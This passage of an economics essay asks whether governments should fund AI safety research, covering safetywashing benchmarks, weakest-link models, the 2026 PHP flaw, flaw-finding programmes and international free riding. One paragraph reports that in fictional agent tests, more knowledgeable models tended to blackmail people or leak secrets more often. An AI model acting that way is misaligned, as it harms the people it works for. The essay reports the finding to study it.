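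Customers also did not pay for everything that safety researchers wanted. A user who enjoys being agreed with, for example, has no reason to pay for a model that agrees less. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the complaint that alignment in practice has become "business alignment", which means fitting models to users' preferences about tasks such as writing code and summarising documents.

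### Research that raises capability as well as safety

If a safety problem shrinks whenever companies build a more capable model, they will reduce it for their own reasons, and public money would largely replace theirs. Ren and colleagues tested how often this happens, using 26 chat models available in 2024. They combined each model's scores on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one "capabilities score", using the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and on each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative number means the more capable models tended to be less safe.

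| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a conversation that people like | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Resisting tricks written by people to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
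| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics scores of the two main American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured general capability. They called presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing", and warned that researchers have a reason to do this in grant applications. A government that paid for higher scores on the first three benchmarks in the table could be subsidising ordinary product development. More capable models also contain more information about weapons.

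A high correlation is grounds for suspicion but not proof. The models differed in size, age and maker, so the correlations cannot show whether a particular research project would have happened without a grant. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

The models of 2024 are now far behind the best, and later work suggests that the pattern depends heavily on what one measures. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how inclined models are to take harmful actions when they work as agents, and found that this kind of safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a popular rating of general quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that even one benchmark could give opposite impressions depending on how it was scored. R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with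 a general knowledge test when they gave safe and unsafe records equal weight, but 0.16 when they counted only how many harmless records a model correctly passed. The second figure had been 0.85 with only nine models, a warning about small samples that also applies to the 2024 study.

They also gave 21 models fictional scenarios with a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, and the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44). On this evidence, companies will improve a model's knowledge of right and wrong as a by-product of improving the model, but its behaviour under temptation needs separate work. The benchmarks can't show how much of that work customers would pay for.

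### Exploratory research and records of failure

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, draws the line between refining known methods and exploring for new ones. Exploration costs a lot before it produces results, which then spread easily to competitors. Trout's examples are young fields such as interpretability, testing for dangerous capabilities, and controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Many experts also doubt that refinements will be enough for much more capable systems, and want designs with safety built in from the start. Trout concludes that we should "strongly suspect" that there is too little of this work and that public grants remain essential, though compulsory insurance might pay for part of it.

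Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. The survey doesn't establish whether spillovers are the reason it has less priority than they want, so that explanation remains a suspicion.

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) expects firms to fix chatbots that give bad customer service, because bad service costs them money. Kraprayoon expects them to neglect research into why models develop unexpected abilities, protection of AI systems against hostile states, and failures that arise when many agents interact. Of these, only the research on unexpected abilities is neglected mainly because its results are hard to sell. Kraprayoon attributes the neglect of protection against hostile states partly to poor coordination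 between companies, and the neglect of failures among agents to doubt about who would be liable. Research grants may help with both, but neither fits Nelson's or Arrow's argument.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make the broadest claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI is making work cheap to do, but checking it remains expensive because it takes people's time, so the ability to verify what AI agents have done becomes the scarce resource. They consider knowledge about verification, test suites and tools to be public goods that the market undersupplies. They want governments to fund shared test sets, registries of outcomes and open-source interpretability, and to pay independent researchers to find weaknesses and publish them before attackers find them. They admit that the researchers may not find them first. This approach is more likely to work for flaws that a developer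 can patch within days than for the pathogen recipe above.

In their model, companies can lower the cost of checking work by sharing records of past cases. Checking one piece of work costs (w × t / S) / χ(K), where w is the checker's wage, t is how long it takes to learn whether the work was good, S is the checker's expertise, and χ(K) is a number that grows with K, the stock of past cases the checker can consult. As an invented example, suppose a check costs $600 with no past cases, and χ(K) = 1 + K/1,000. If ten companies each have 1,000 cases, with no overlap between them, each company pays $300 a check. If they pooled their records, each would pay about $55.

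Yet the same paper describes verification as increasingly companies' "most defensible" technology and advises investors to back firms that own hard-to-copy records of failures. If that is right, companies can exclude those who don't pay, and they have good reason to collect the records. Arrow's analysis is consistent with both halves of the paper, because the more successfully a firm captures the value of what it knows, the less use everyone else gets from it. The main problem would then be that firms share too little, rather than that they produce too little, and requiring them to report failures might fix it and cost less than funding research. The case for public funding is stronger where no company would collect the records, as with rare failures that harm only outsiders.

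### Do companies already publish enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the term "assurance science" for research that makes AI reliable, and calls it a "collective good" that the market will not provide fast enough. The group blames both competition and the difficulty of the problem, since developers cannot determine a model's purposes from its code as they can with ordinary software. Difficulty alone is a weak argument for public funding, because a problem too hard for OpenAI may well be too hard for a university with a grant. It supports public funding only to the extent that it makes the returns too uncertain for a company, which is Arrow's point about risk. The group's model for success is the Human Genome Project, a government programme whose results others could build on.

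A natural reply is that AI companies already publish much of their safety work. Christiano and colleagues published the method of training models with human feedback. Anthropic published a version in which an AI supplies much of the feedback, and OpenAI published a method for training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. There seems to be no count of how much safety work the companies withhold, so it is unclear whether these papers are typical.

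Companies also have motives to share safety research. Publication attracts researchers, and a bad accident at one firm can damage them all. Trout describes how American nuclear operators set up an institute in response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to inspect their plants and circulate good practice. They did this without waiting for a research subsidy, although a federal regulator with the power to revoke licences backed the arrangement.

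Publication shows only that knowledge spreads once someone has paid to produce it. A company that publishes everything gives up the chance to charge for its findings, so it has more reason to choose projects that pay in some other way. It can also stop supporting open research. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) describes three decades in which American research split, with universities doing the science and large corporations concentrating on development. In Scientific American's *Basic Science Can't Survive without Government Funding*, the founder of Microsoft Research recalls that basic research was never its mission because investors would not have accepted the expense. Xerox invented the modern graphical interface, but Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it.

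*A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quickly dismisses the more radical view that industry and philanthropy will fund all the science society needs, noting that private drug companies rely heavily on publicly funded knowledge. In AI safety, the philanthropic half of that view is more plausible. Arrow's argument requires a funder that does not need a profit, and a foundation fits that description as well as a government does. Even on the lower estimate, donors gave AI safety more than twenty times CAISI's budget in 2025.

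The public-good argument covers exploratory research, common test methods and records of failure that no firm would gather or share. It gives little support to funding better instruction-following or one company's filters. Research that produces dangerous findings needs a non-commercial funder because the findings cannot be sold safely. Whether that funder should be the government depends on what donors leave unfunded. Donors are likely to leave larger gaps in work that needs classified information or must continue for decades than in work that ends in a paper.

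## What if everyone's safety depends on a few critical links?

Some kinds of protection are only as strong as their weakest link, so strengthening the other links achieves nothing. In the arguments from externalities and public goods, by contrast, safety adds up, and a dollar of effort from one company protects people about as well as a dollar from another. Where safety depends on the weakest link, a small sum can do a lot of good if it reaches the right recipient, while a large sum spent elsewhere can do none.

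### The sum, the maximum and the minimum

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round island called Anarchia. The blog post *flooding and weak link game* (2012) retells the story with four landowners, who each build a dyke along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) expresses this rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what each person contributes and X is the protection they all get.

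Hirshleifer compared this weakest-link rule with two others. Under total effort, contributions add up, as when neighbours pile sandbags on a single wall. Under best shot, only the largest contribution matters, as when a city has several walls, one behind another, and its safety depends on the highest.

Suppose four actors have protection levels of 9, 8, 8 and 3, and a government can pay for one more unit.

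| Rule | Protection now | What one extra unit adds | Who should get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort (sum) | 28 | 1, whoever gets it | Whoever can produce it most cheaply |
| Best shot (maximum) | 9 | 1 if it goes to the actor at 9, otherwise nothing | The actor at 9 |
| Weakest link (minimum) | 3 | 1 if it goes to the actor at 3, otherwise nothing | The actor at 3 |

Under the weakest-link rule, 16 of the three stronger actors' units protect nobody. Giving the weakest actor five units would raise everyone's protection from 3 to 8. Three actors would then be at 8, so raising protection to 9 would take three more units, and each step beyond that would take four. The weakest-link argument for public money is therefore strong while one actor lags far behind, and it weakens as that actor catches up.

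The rules also affect how tempting it is to rely on others' efforts. If efforts add up, my neighbour's sandbags can replace mine, but if the lowest dyke determines how well we are all protected, my neighbour's higher dyke gives me more reason to raise my own. Hirshleifer therefore expected the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with participants who chose one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

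If people free ride least when everyone's safety depends on the weakest link, it isn't obvious why the government should fund AI safety.

### Varian's answer

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) applies the three rules to computer systems and suggests the answer is that actors differ. Each actor gains v if the system works and pays c for each unit of effort. When reliability depends on total effort, the actor with the highest ratio of v to c makes all the effort and the rest free ride. When it depends on the weakest link, the actor with the lowest ratio sets the reliability for everyone. In that case, identical actors can reach the best level without help, however many there are.

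Suppose four organisations each gain $10 million if a shared system works, and the chance that it works is 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the lowest effort any of them makes, in units. A unit of effort costs three of them $0.5 million and the fourth $2.5 million. The fourth stops when the gain from another unit equals its cost (10e⁻ˣ = 2.5), at 1.39 units, which gives a 75% chance. The other three would choose 3 units and a 95% chance if the fourth matched them, but extra effort from them alone is useless, so they stop at 1.39 too. The best level for the group is 2.3 units each, which gives a 90% chance.

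If the government pays 60% of the fourth organisation's costs, that organisation chooses 2.3 units and the others match it without a subsidy. The subsidy costs about $3.5 million and leaves the group, including taxpayers, about $2.3 million better off. The same subsidy to any of the other three would change nothing.

Taxpayers may not be needed, though. The fourth organisation would lose only about $0.8 million by raising its effort to the best level on its own, and each of the others would gain about $1 million, so any one of them could cover the loss and still be better off. Such an arrangement is harder when a million users each gain a few dollars, because no single user gains enough to cover the cost.

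Adding actors makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, if each new actor may be less able or less willing than the existing ones. A growing number of frontier developers could therefore help research while making safety worse. The weakest-link game also has many stable outcomes. If everyone expects low effort, nobody gains by doing more, even if all would prefer that everyone did more. A published standard can then help just by setting shared expectations, and it costs far less than a subsidy.

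### Heartbleed and the PHP flaw

Open-source software, which anyone may use and copy for free, comes closest to Varian's fourth organisation. OpenSSL, an open-source library, encrypts much of the web's traffic. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read servers' memory, including their encryption keys. At the time, OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received less than $2,000 a year in donations, according to the French article *Le manque de personnel et de financement explique la récente secousse*. The Linux Foundation responded by setting up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, with money from technology companies, to support such projects.

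Twelve years later it happened again with PHP, a programming language that may run up to 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Geo News' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) lists some of the sites that went offline: the Paris police prefecture, the Belgian foreign ministry, and the Dutch parliament, cybersecurity centre and digital identity service. The US National Security Agency told organisations to patch at once or disconnect. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its own advice.

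The developers had seen signs of the problem two years earlier. In 2024, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a government body that funds open-source software, commissioned a security audit of PHP. The audit took two months, and its budget covered only the most critical code, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing problems from the audit, a contracted developer noticed a fault in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, so clearer problems took priority. Each proposed fix also had a drawback, such as breaking older programs, and the developers could not agree on one, according to the Japanese site @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*.

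The work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif and OpenAI, both using AI, independently reported attacks that exploited the fault. The developers then made it their top priority and had a fix ten weeks later. The foundation that supports PHP blamed the delay on a "structural failure" in its resources and how it made decisions, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

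Money was therefore only part of the problem. The foundation had one full-time employee, its director, and 14 mostly part-time contractors, the director told Reuters (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, The Straits Times). More staff might have settled the argument over the fix in 2024, but a bigger team that still needed everyone's agreement might also have stalled. The foundation has since changed how it escalates difficult decisions.

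The damage is also disputed. ITPro reports that three weeks after the fix there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and that some experts thought the alarm had been excessive. Most of the known damage came from the shutdowns, but these still show how many unrelated agencies depended on one project.

In Varian's model, if an attack costs the attacker more, relative to the prize, than defence costs the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender can do less. If the cost of attacking falls far enough, the defender has to do as much as it can. AI tools lower that cost by making it easier to combine small faults into a working attack, so a flaw that was reasonable to fix later in 2024 was an emergency in 2026.

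### Flaws found and flaws fixed

AI companies now pay for much of the search for such flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model to look for them. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and lists its findings in a public ledger.

The security firm VulnCheck reviewed that ledger in November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 1,654 of the 7,349 entries were duplicates, Anthropic had withdrawn 419, and another 193 had not yet gone to the software's maintainers. That left 4,866 open reports and 217 flaws marked as fixed, or about one fix for every 22 open reports.

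Anthropic (2026) reports better figures on its dashboard, where maintainers have patched 629 (12%) of the 5,087 flaws reported in 680 projects. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, says the numbers differ because the 629 includes every reported flaw for which a fix has since come out, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its critique by advertising its own product.

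Many of the reports were new, so either share would look low even if maintainers were working quickly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows that the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between early September and early November. But the number marked as fixed rose only from 202 to 217 over the same period, although more than 2,000 older entries were still open.

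Not all of the reports need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. In an analysis cited by KIberblick, Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. PHP's developers have dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports since July, according to @IT.

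Software security is limited by the slowest of four steps: finding a flaw, checking that it is real, writing a patch and getting users to install it. Anthropic's *glasswing initial update* says that finding flaws has become "vastly more straightforward" and that the bottleneck is people who can assess and repair them. If so, more money for finding flaws would add little, and could even do harm, because false reports take up time that maintainers could spend on patches.

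KIberblick's own scanning project suggests that it helps to verify flaws before reporting them to maintainers. It reported 120 verified flaws in 15 projects and says that 80% now have fixes. The effort is tiny, and the people who run it also assessed it and may have picked responsive projects. Still, the results support paying people to verify flaws as well as paying programmers.

### Who pays the maintainers

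Maintainers of shared software meet most of the conditions for public support. They cannot charge users, because the code is free. They bear almost none of the cost when it fails, and each user's stake is too small to make paying worthwhile. Hiring ten security engineers at $200,000 each would cost only $2 million a year. If an incident like October's costs $100 million (an invented figure), the engineers would be worth their pay if they cut the yearly chance of such an incident by two percentage points.

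So far, companies have paid for most of this work. Firms that sell products built on PHP founded the PHP Foundation in 2021, after one of PHP's main programmers left to work on something else. Within 11 days, they and other donors committed about $280,000 a year, including $100,000 from the software company JetBrains, according to WP Tavern's *PHP Foundation Gains Momentum with $280K Estimated Annual Budget on Open Collective*. Governments have contributed mainly through Germany's audit. Most recently, the foundation hired a security engineer on a six-month contract with a grant from Alpha-Omega, an industry-backed security project (The PHP Foundation, 2026). Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers handle bug reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

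An opponent of public funding can say that businesses organised themselves without a subsidy. A supporter can reply that they acted only after a departure in one case and a disaster in the other, and that their response was modest. The foundation's director still calls PHP "incredibly under-funded". Germany's experience suggests a narrower lesson, that a grant that ends with a report leaves the follow-up work as the weak link. Public money paid for the audit that led to the discovery of the fault, but nobody paid enough people to follow it up.

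Paying maintainers would also leave other weak links in place. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security*. Even a perfect patch can't protect a server whose owner never installs it, and there are far too many such owners to subsidise.

Repairing PHP limits the damage someone can do by misusing a model, so it belongs with the spending on defences that makes up most of Britain's announced package, rather than with AI safety research. It may still prevent more harm from AI per pound than a good deal of that research.

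### When the critical link is an AI company

Another worry is that AI companies are themselves becoming critical links. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, argues that these companies have a reason to make themselves hard to do without before the public pays attention. Fox describes three forms of dependence. The economy may come to rely on AI so heavily that the industry is "too big to fail", as some banks were in 2008. Armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure may tie themselves to particular suppliers. And AI systems that help build their successors may set a course that governments cannot easily stop.

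Fox thinks that an accident or mass job losses will eventually bring calls for tougher rules, but that by then the companies will have more bargaining power. Because regulation is politically out of reach in the meantime, Fox recommends a Global Alignment Fund for research into keeping powerful AI under human control, which would be cheap and easier for all parties to accept. Fox calculates that eleven countries with AI safety institutes, or plans for them, could increase world spending on such research almost tenfold by adding 1% of what their governments spend on research and development.

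The arithmetic roughly works on Fox's assumptions. The eleven economies produce about $60 trillion a year. If they spend 3% of that on research and development, and governments provide a fifth of it, public R&D spending is $360 billion, and 1% of that is $3.6 billion. Fox put world spending on alignment at no more than $400 million, but that figure is out of date. One estimate of AI safety philanthropy for 2026 is $1.8 billion, so the fund would at most triple spending.

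Dependence strengthens the case for spending more on safety before an accident. A company that expects a rescue has less to lose, so it has less reason to spend on safety, just as it does when there is a gap in liability law. And a government that relies on a system too heavily to switch it off when it is faulty has more reason to make sure it works.

The argument that this dependence justifies a research fund is much weaker. Better alignment research would not make a supplier easier to replace or give a ministry more leverage over it. Companies might also see the fund as a promise of help and become less careful. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly made large banks hold more capital and plan for their own failure, at the banks' expense. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to require that critical services can switch to another model or run without one, and to have officials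 who can judge the models for themselves.

How critical any one AI company is also depends on the kind of failure. Suppose four developers offer similar services and each has a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year. If customers can switch, they need only one working supplier, which makes this resemble a best-shot problem. If the outages are also independent, the chance that all four developers have one in the same year is one in 100 million. Now suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is almost 4%, and it rises with each additional developer. Preventing accidents resembles a weakest-link problem because every developer has to avoid them.

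Outages at different AI developers would not be independent, because developers may share chips, cloud providers and power. Some users also depend more heavily on a single developer than others do. The PHP team used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to examine its code, so the defence of widely shared software already relies on a few AI companies, but having two suppliers makes the team less dependent on either one.

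### Where the argument stops working

The weakest-link argument applies poorly to safety research, because discovering a method is closer to a best-shot problem, in which the most successful attempt determines the result. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model, everyone can use it, and the fourth-best attempt adds nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, a government would fund the weakest laboratory, which makes little sense here. In a best-shot problem, it should fund the strongest laboratory, or several strong ones if nobody can tell in advance which will succeed. If five teams each have an independent 10% chance of success, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds.

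A reliable test for deception protects people from the least careful developer only if that developer runs it. A government could therefore fund the discovery of such a test very well and still not improve overall safety.

Money may not help at that point. A subsidy looks promising for PHP because its maintainers wanted to do more and lacked the means. A careless AI developer may have billions of dollars and little interest in safety. In Varian's terms, the developer has a low v, while the maintainers have a high c. A subsidy lowers c, but if v is close to zero, the developer has little reason to do even very cheap safety work. The developer can also refuse the grant, or the inspectors who come with it.

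Varian proposes a legal standard under which a court sets a level of due care, and anyone who falls short of it pays the others' losses if the system fails. Strict liability does worse in a weakest-link system, because people who are sure of compensation stop taking care, and one careless party is enough to bring the system down. This problem matters less when victims could not have protected themselves, the case that Weil's proposal for strict liability mainly addresses.

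The argument is also weaker when the critical link is a profitable developer or cloud provider. Unlike a volunteer project, such a company has the income to pay for its own protection, and a government can require it to do so or charge it for the cost.

Few systems follow the minimum rule exactly. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) studies "weaker-link" cases, in which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. In a simple engineering version, a system needs every part to work and the parts fail independently, so the chance that it works is the product of their individual chances, as APMdigest's *Availability Probabilities* explains. Four parts that work 90%, 80%, 80% and 30% of the time give a system that works about 17% of the time, which is worse than its worst part. Improving the 30% part by ten points raises the total to 23%, while improving the 90% part by ten points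 still helps but raises it only to 19%.

Layers of defence work the opposite way. Suppose the same four numbers are the shares of attacks that four independent layers stop, and an attacker has to get past every layer. Only about 0.3% of attacks get through. Raising one of the 80% layers to 90% halves that number, while raising the 30% layer to 40% cuts it by only a seventh, so money is better spent on an 80% layer than on the weakest one.

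AI misuse has both structures, because a criminal who can choose among models needs only one developer with poor safeguards, but may still have to get past a website's firewall and updated software to attack it. When the PHP flaws became public, the security company Cloudflare changed its firewall rules to block attacks until websites could install the fix, according to *European governments shut down online services as hackers exploit critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026). Where a second layer exists, a careless developer does less harm, and strengthening that layer may be cheaper than reforming the developer.

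## Why should one country pay when the whole world benefits?

If British taxpayers fund a test for dangerous AI models, the test works just as well in Brazil. Britain bears the whole cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit, so each government has a reason to wait for another to act. The five developers who each wanted the others to build a $50 million tool had the same problem, but a government could tax all five, while nobody can tax all governments.

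### A large country and a small one

Suppose, as an invented example, that spending S million dollars on AI safety research prevents 200 × √S million dollars of harm worldwide. An extra dollar then prevents 100/√S dollars of harm, so each dollar prevents less harm than the one before. The world as a whole should keep spending until an extra dollar prevents only a dollar of harm, which happens at $10 billion.

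Suppose also that countries suffer harm in proportion to the size of their economies. The largest country, with 25% of the world economy, stops spending when another dollar saves it only one dollar (25/√S = 1), which happens at $625 million. A small country with 3% would spend $9 million if nobody else spent anything. But once the large country has spent its $625 million, another dollar prevents $4 of harm worldwide, of which the small country saves 12 cents. So every country except the largest spends nothing.

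| | Large country | Small country | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, each for itself | $625m | 0 | $625m |
| Net gain | $625m | $150m | $4.4bn |
| Spending, if all pay in proportion to their benefit | $2.5bn | $300m | $10bn |
| Net gain | $2.5bn | $300m | $10bn |

Both countries prefer the shared budget to the first arrangement. But if the others would keep paying without it, the small country could leave, save $300 million and lose only about $9 million worth of protection. A shared budget therefore has to make each country's payment conditional on the others paying too.

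Actual spending does not follow this pattern. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy and Britain about 3%, yet Britain's AISI has six to eight times the funding of America's CAISI. American science grants, companies and donors narrow the gap, but a British government that cared only about its share of a worldwide benefit would have little reason to run the better-funded institute.

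### AI safety as a global public good

A global public good is a public good that benefits every country, such as a stable climate. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask how well the term fits AI safety. Their paper came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank.

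Everyone benefits if AI systems are safe, but the researchers and computing power needed to make them safe are scarce, and a country can keep its safety tools secret. The case for one country paying is strongest for work that does not make AI more capable, such as monitoring tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, procedures for handling incidents, audit tools and shutdown mechanisms. It is weaker for alignment research, improvements in reliability and methods for supervising very capable systems, because these may also help a rival build better AI.

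Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. Blomquist and colleagues use interpretability as an example of research that can make AI more capable, but later list interpretability tools among the work that governments could credibly separate from capabilities. A government deciding what to publish would have to settle such cases one by one.

Countries that try to cooperate on AI safety may face three problems. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build advanced AI may feel less responsible for it. Sharing safety research may improve competitors' capabilities. And developing countries may see safety requirements set by countries that already have the technology as a barrier to getting technology they need.

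Other fields have faced similar problems. In climate negotiations, poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would stop them industrialising, so the UN climate convention included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Disease control depends on surveillance everywhere, because an outbreak can start anywhere, yet the world undersupplied vaccines and medical equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nuclear safety began with national rules, and the accident at Three Mile Island led to reforms in the United States before it contributed to international standards.

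Blomquist and colleagues cite nuclear power, aviation and food safety as evidence that countries can start with national and regional measures and build up to global ones. But accidents drove much of that progress, and the researchers warn that adding safety measures after a powerful system is in use will probably be far harder.

The term "global public good" has more support among scientists than among governments. Leading AI researchers from China and the West applied it to AI safety in a statement from Venice in September 2024. That month, a UN advisory body used it for pooled scientific knowledge about AI, and the 21 signatories of the Manhattan Declaration used it for AI more broadly. A Chinese report from July 2024 has the term in its title, and Blomquist and colleagues list its authors as "government and academic institutions". In their survey, no national government comes closer to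 using the term.

### What a country gets for itself

The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough from a public good to justify paying for it alone. The large country in the example is such a member. To justify paying, smaller countries need benefits that they do not have to share.

One reason a country might pay is to protect its own systems. In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced a task force to defend government systems against rogue AI. Two pilot projects had already used advanced AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in those systems, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain keeps most of the benefit of fixing them, so free riding hardly matters. But self-protection explains spending on such defences better than spending on research that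 anyone can read.

A country may also pay to gain influence over standards. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Britain has no major AI developer and wants a leading role in assessing the risks. The United States has a similar motive. NIST (2026) said that CAISI would use its place in the international network of institutes to "advocate for U.S. interests", and noted that the network's early consensus on testing reflected much of CAISI's own work. CAISI managed this on $10 million a year, so influence need not cost much. But countries partly compete for influence, so the wish for it can raise spending without directing it to the research the world most lacks.

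Governments also want early access to models so they can test them before release. Unlike a published test, this access is not a global public good, because others can take it away. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials had judged them secure. AISI said Anthropic had told it that no organisation outside the United States had the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Britain announced in October that it had regained access, but Narayan admitted that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

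### Do countries that handle accidents well come out ahead?

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that managing AI risk can give a country a lasting economic advantage. It starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. If AI agents regularly cause such accidents, the winner of the AI race will be the country with the largest total of benefits minus costs over many years, which may not be the first country to build the most advanced system.

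Jackson describes four futures in which AI brings large benefits but does different amounts of damage, from occasional small "fires" to a "firestorm" whose costs far exceed the benefits. In the two middle futures, costs and benefits are nearly equal. Jackson illustrates these two with a runner-up that gets the technology later but suffers 5% less damage, and eventually overtakes the leader.

The result depends heavily on how close the costs are to the benefits. For illustration, suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the leader has a five-year head start.

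| Jackson's scenario | Leader's yearly damage | Leader's net | Runner-up's net | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | 400 years after it starts |
| 2. Small net benefit | 98 | 2 | 6.9 | 2 years after it starts |
| 3. Small net cost | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead when it starts |
| 4. Significant net cost | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Already ahead, though both lose |

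A small advantage in safety is therefore decisive only if AI does nearly as much harm as good, or more. The illustration leaves out the cost of achieving the 5% reduction. Jackson thinks the first scenario is the likely best case on the evidence so far, since most incidents have done little damage and have hurt mainly those who caused them. Jackson presents risk management partly as insurance, because nobody knows which scenario will occur. In the fourth scenario, a country worried only about its own accidents would do best not to use AI at all, but Jackson expects the damage to spread across borders by then, so staying out would not be enough to protect it.

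This gives governments a selfish reason to prepare for accidents, and Jackson finds that American, Chinese and European strategies largely overlook it. It does much less to solve the free-rider problem. Jackson says the strategy is "less about how models are developed" than about how a society uses them, and that late adopters can learn at early adopters' expense. A country could follow this advice by hardening its power grid and hospitals while waiting for others to publish the safety research.

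### The race between two countries

If two countries are racing to build advanced AI, either may also fear that time spent on safety will let the other win. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, models this as a game. Artificial general intelligence here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

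Each country chooses either to proceed carefully or to race, which is faster but puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that finishes first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. When both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. When only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x. Racing alone therefore raises a country's expected reward, before subtracting c, by (0.5 − x)(A − B).

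If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3 and c = 8, so the gain from racing is 12. Each country expects 70 if both are careful and 62 if both race. If only one races, it expects 74 and the careful one expects 50. Each therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and expect 62 instead of 70.

If c is 15, a country that races alone gets only 67, so when both countries are careful, neither has a reason to start racing. Both racing is also stable, because each gets 55 and a country that slows down alone gets 43. This is a coordination game, in which each country needs to trust that the other will be careful.

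Abraham and colleagues do not model shared safety research, but it could enter their game in three ways.

| What the research does | Change in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes racing less dangerous | c falls from 15 to 8 | A coordination game becomes a prisoner's dilemma |
| Convinces both governments that the danger is greater than they thought | c rises from 8 to 15 | The dilemma becomes a coordination game |
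| Makes careful development faster | x rises from 0.3 to 0.4, so the gain from racing falls to 6 | The dilemma becomes a coordination game |

In the first row, research that makes racing safer leaves each country 7 better off if the two were going to race anyway. If they would have held back, the same research gives them an incentive to race, which leaves each 8 worse off. Funders who expect a race and funders who hope to prevent one therefore have reason to support different projects, though research that lets a careful developer keep up is useful to both.

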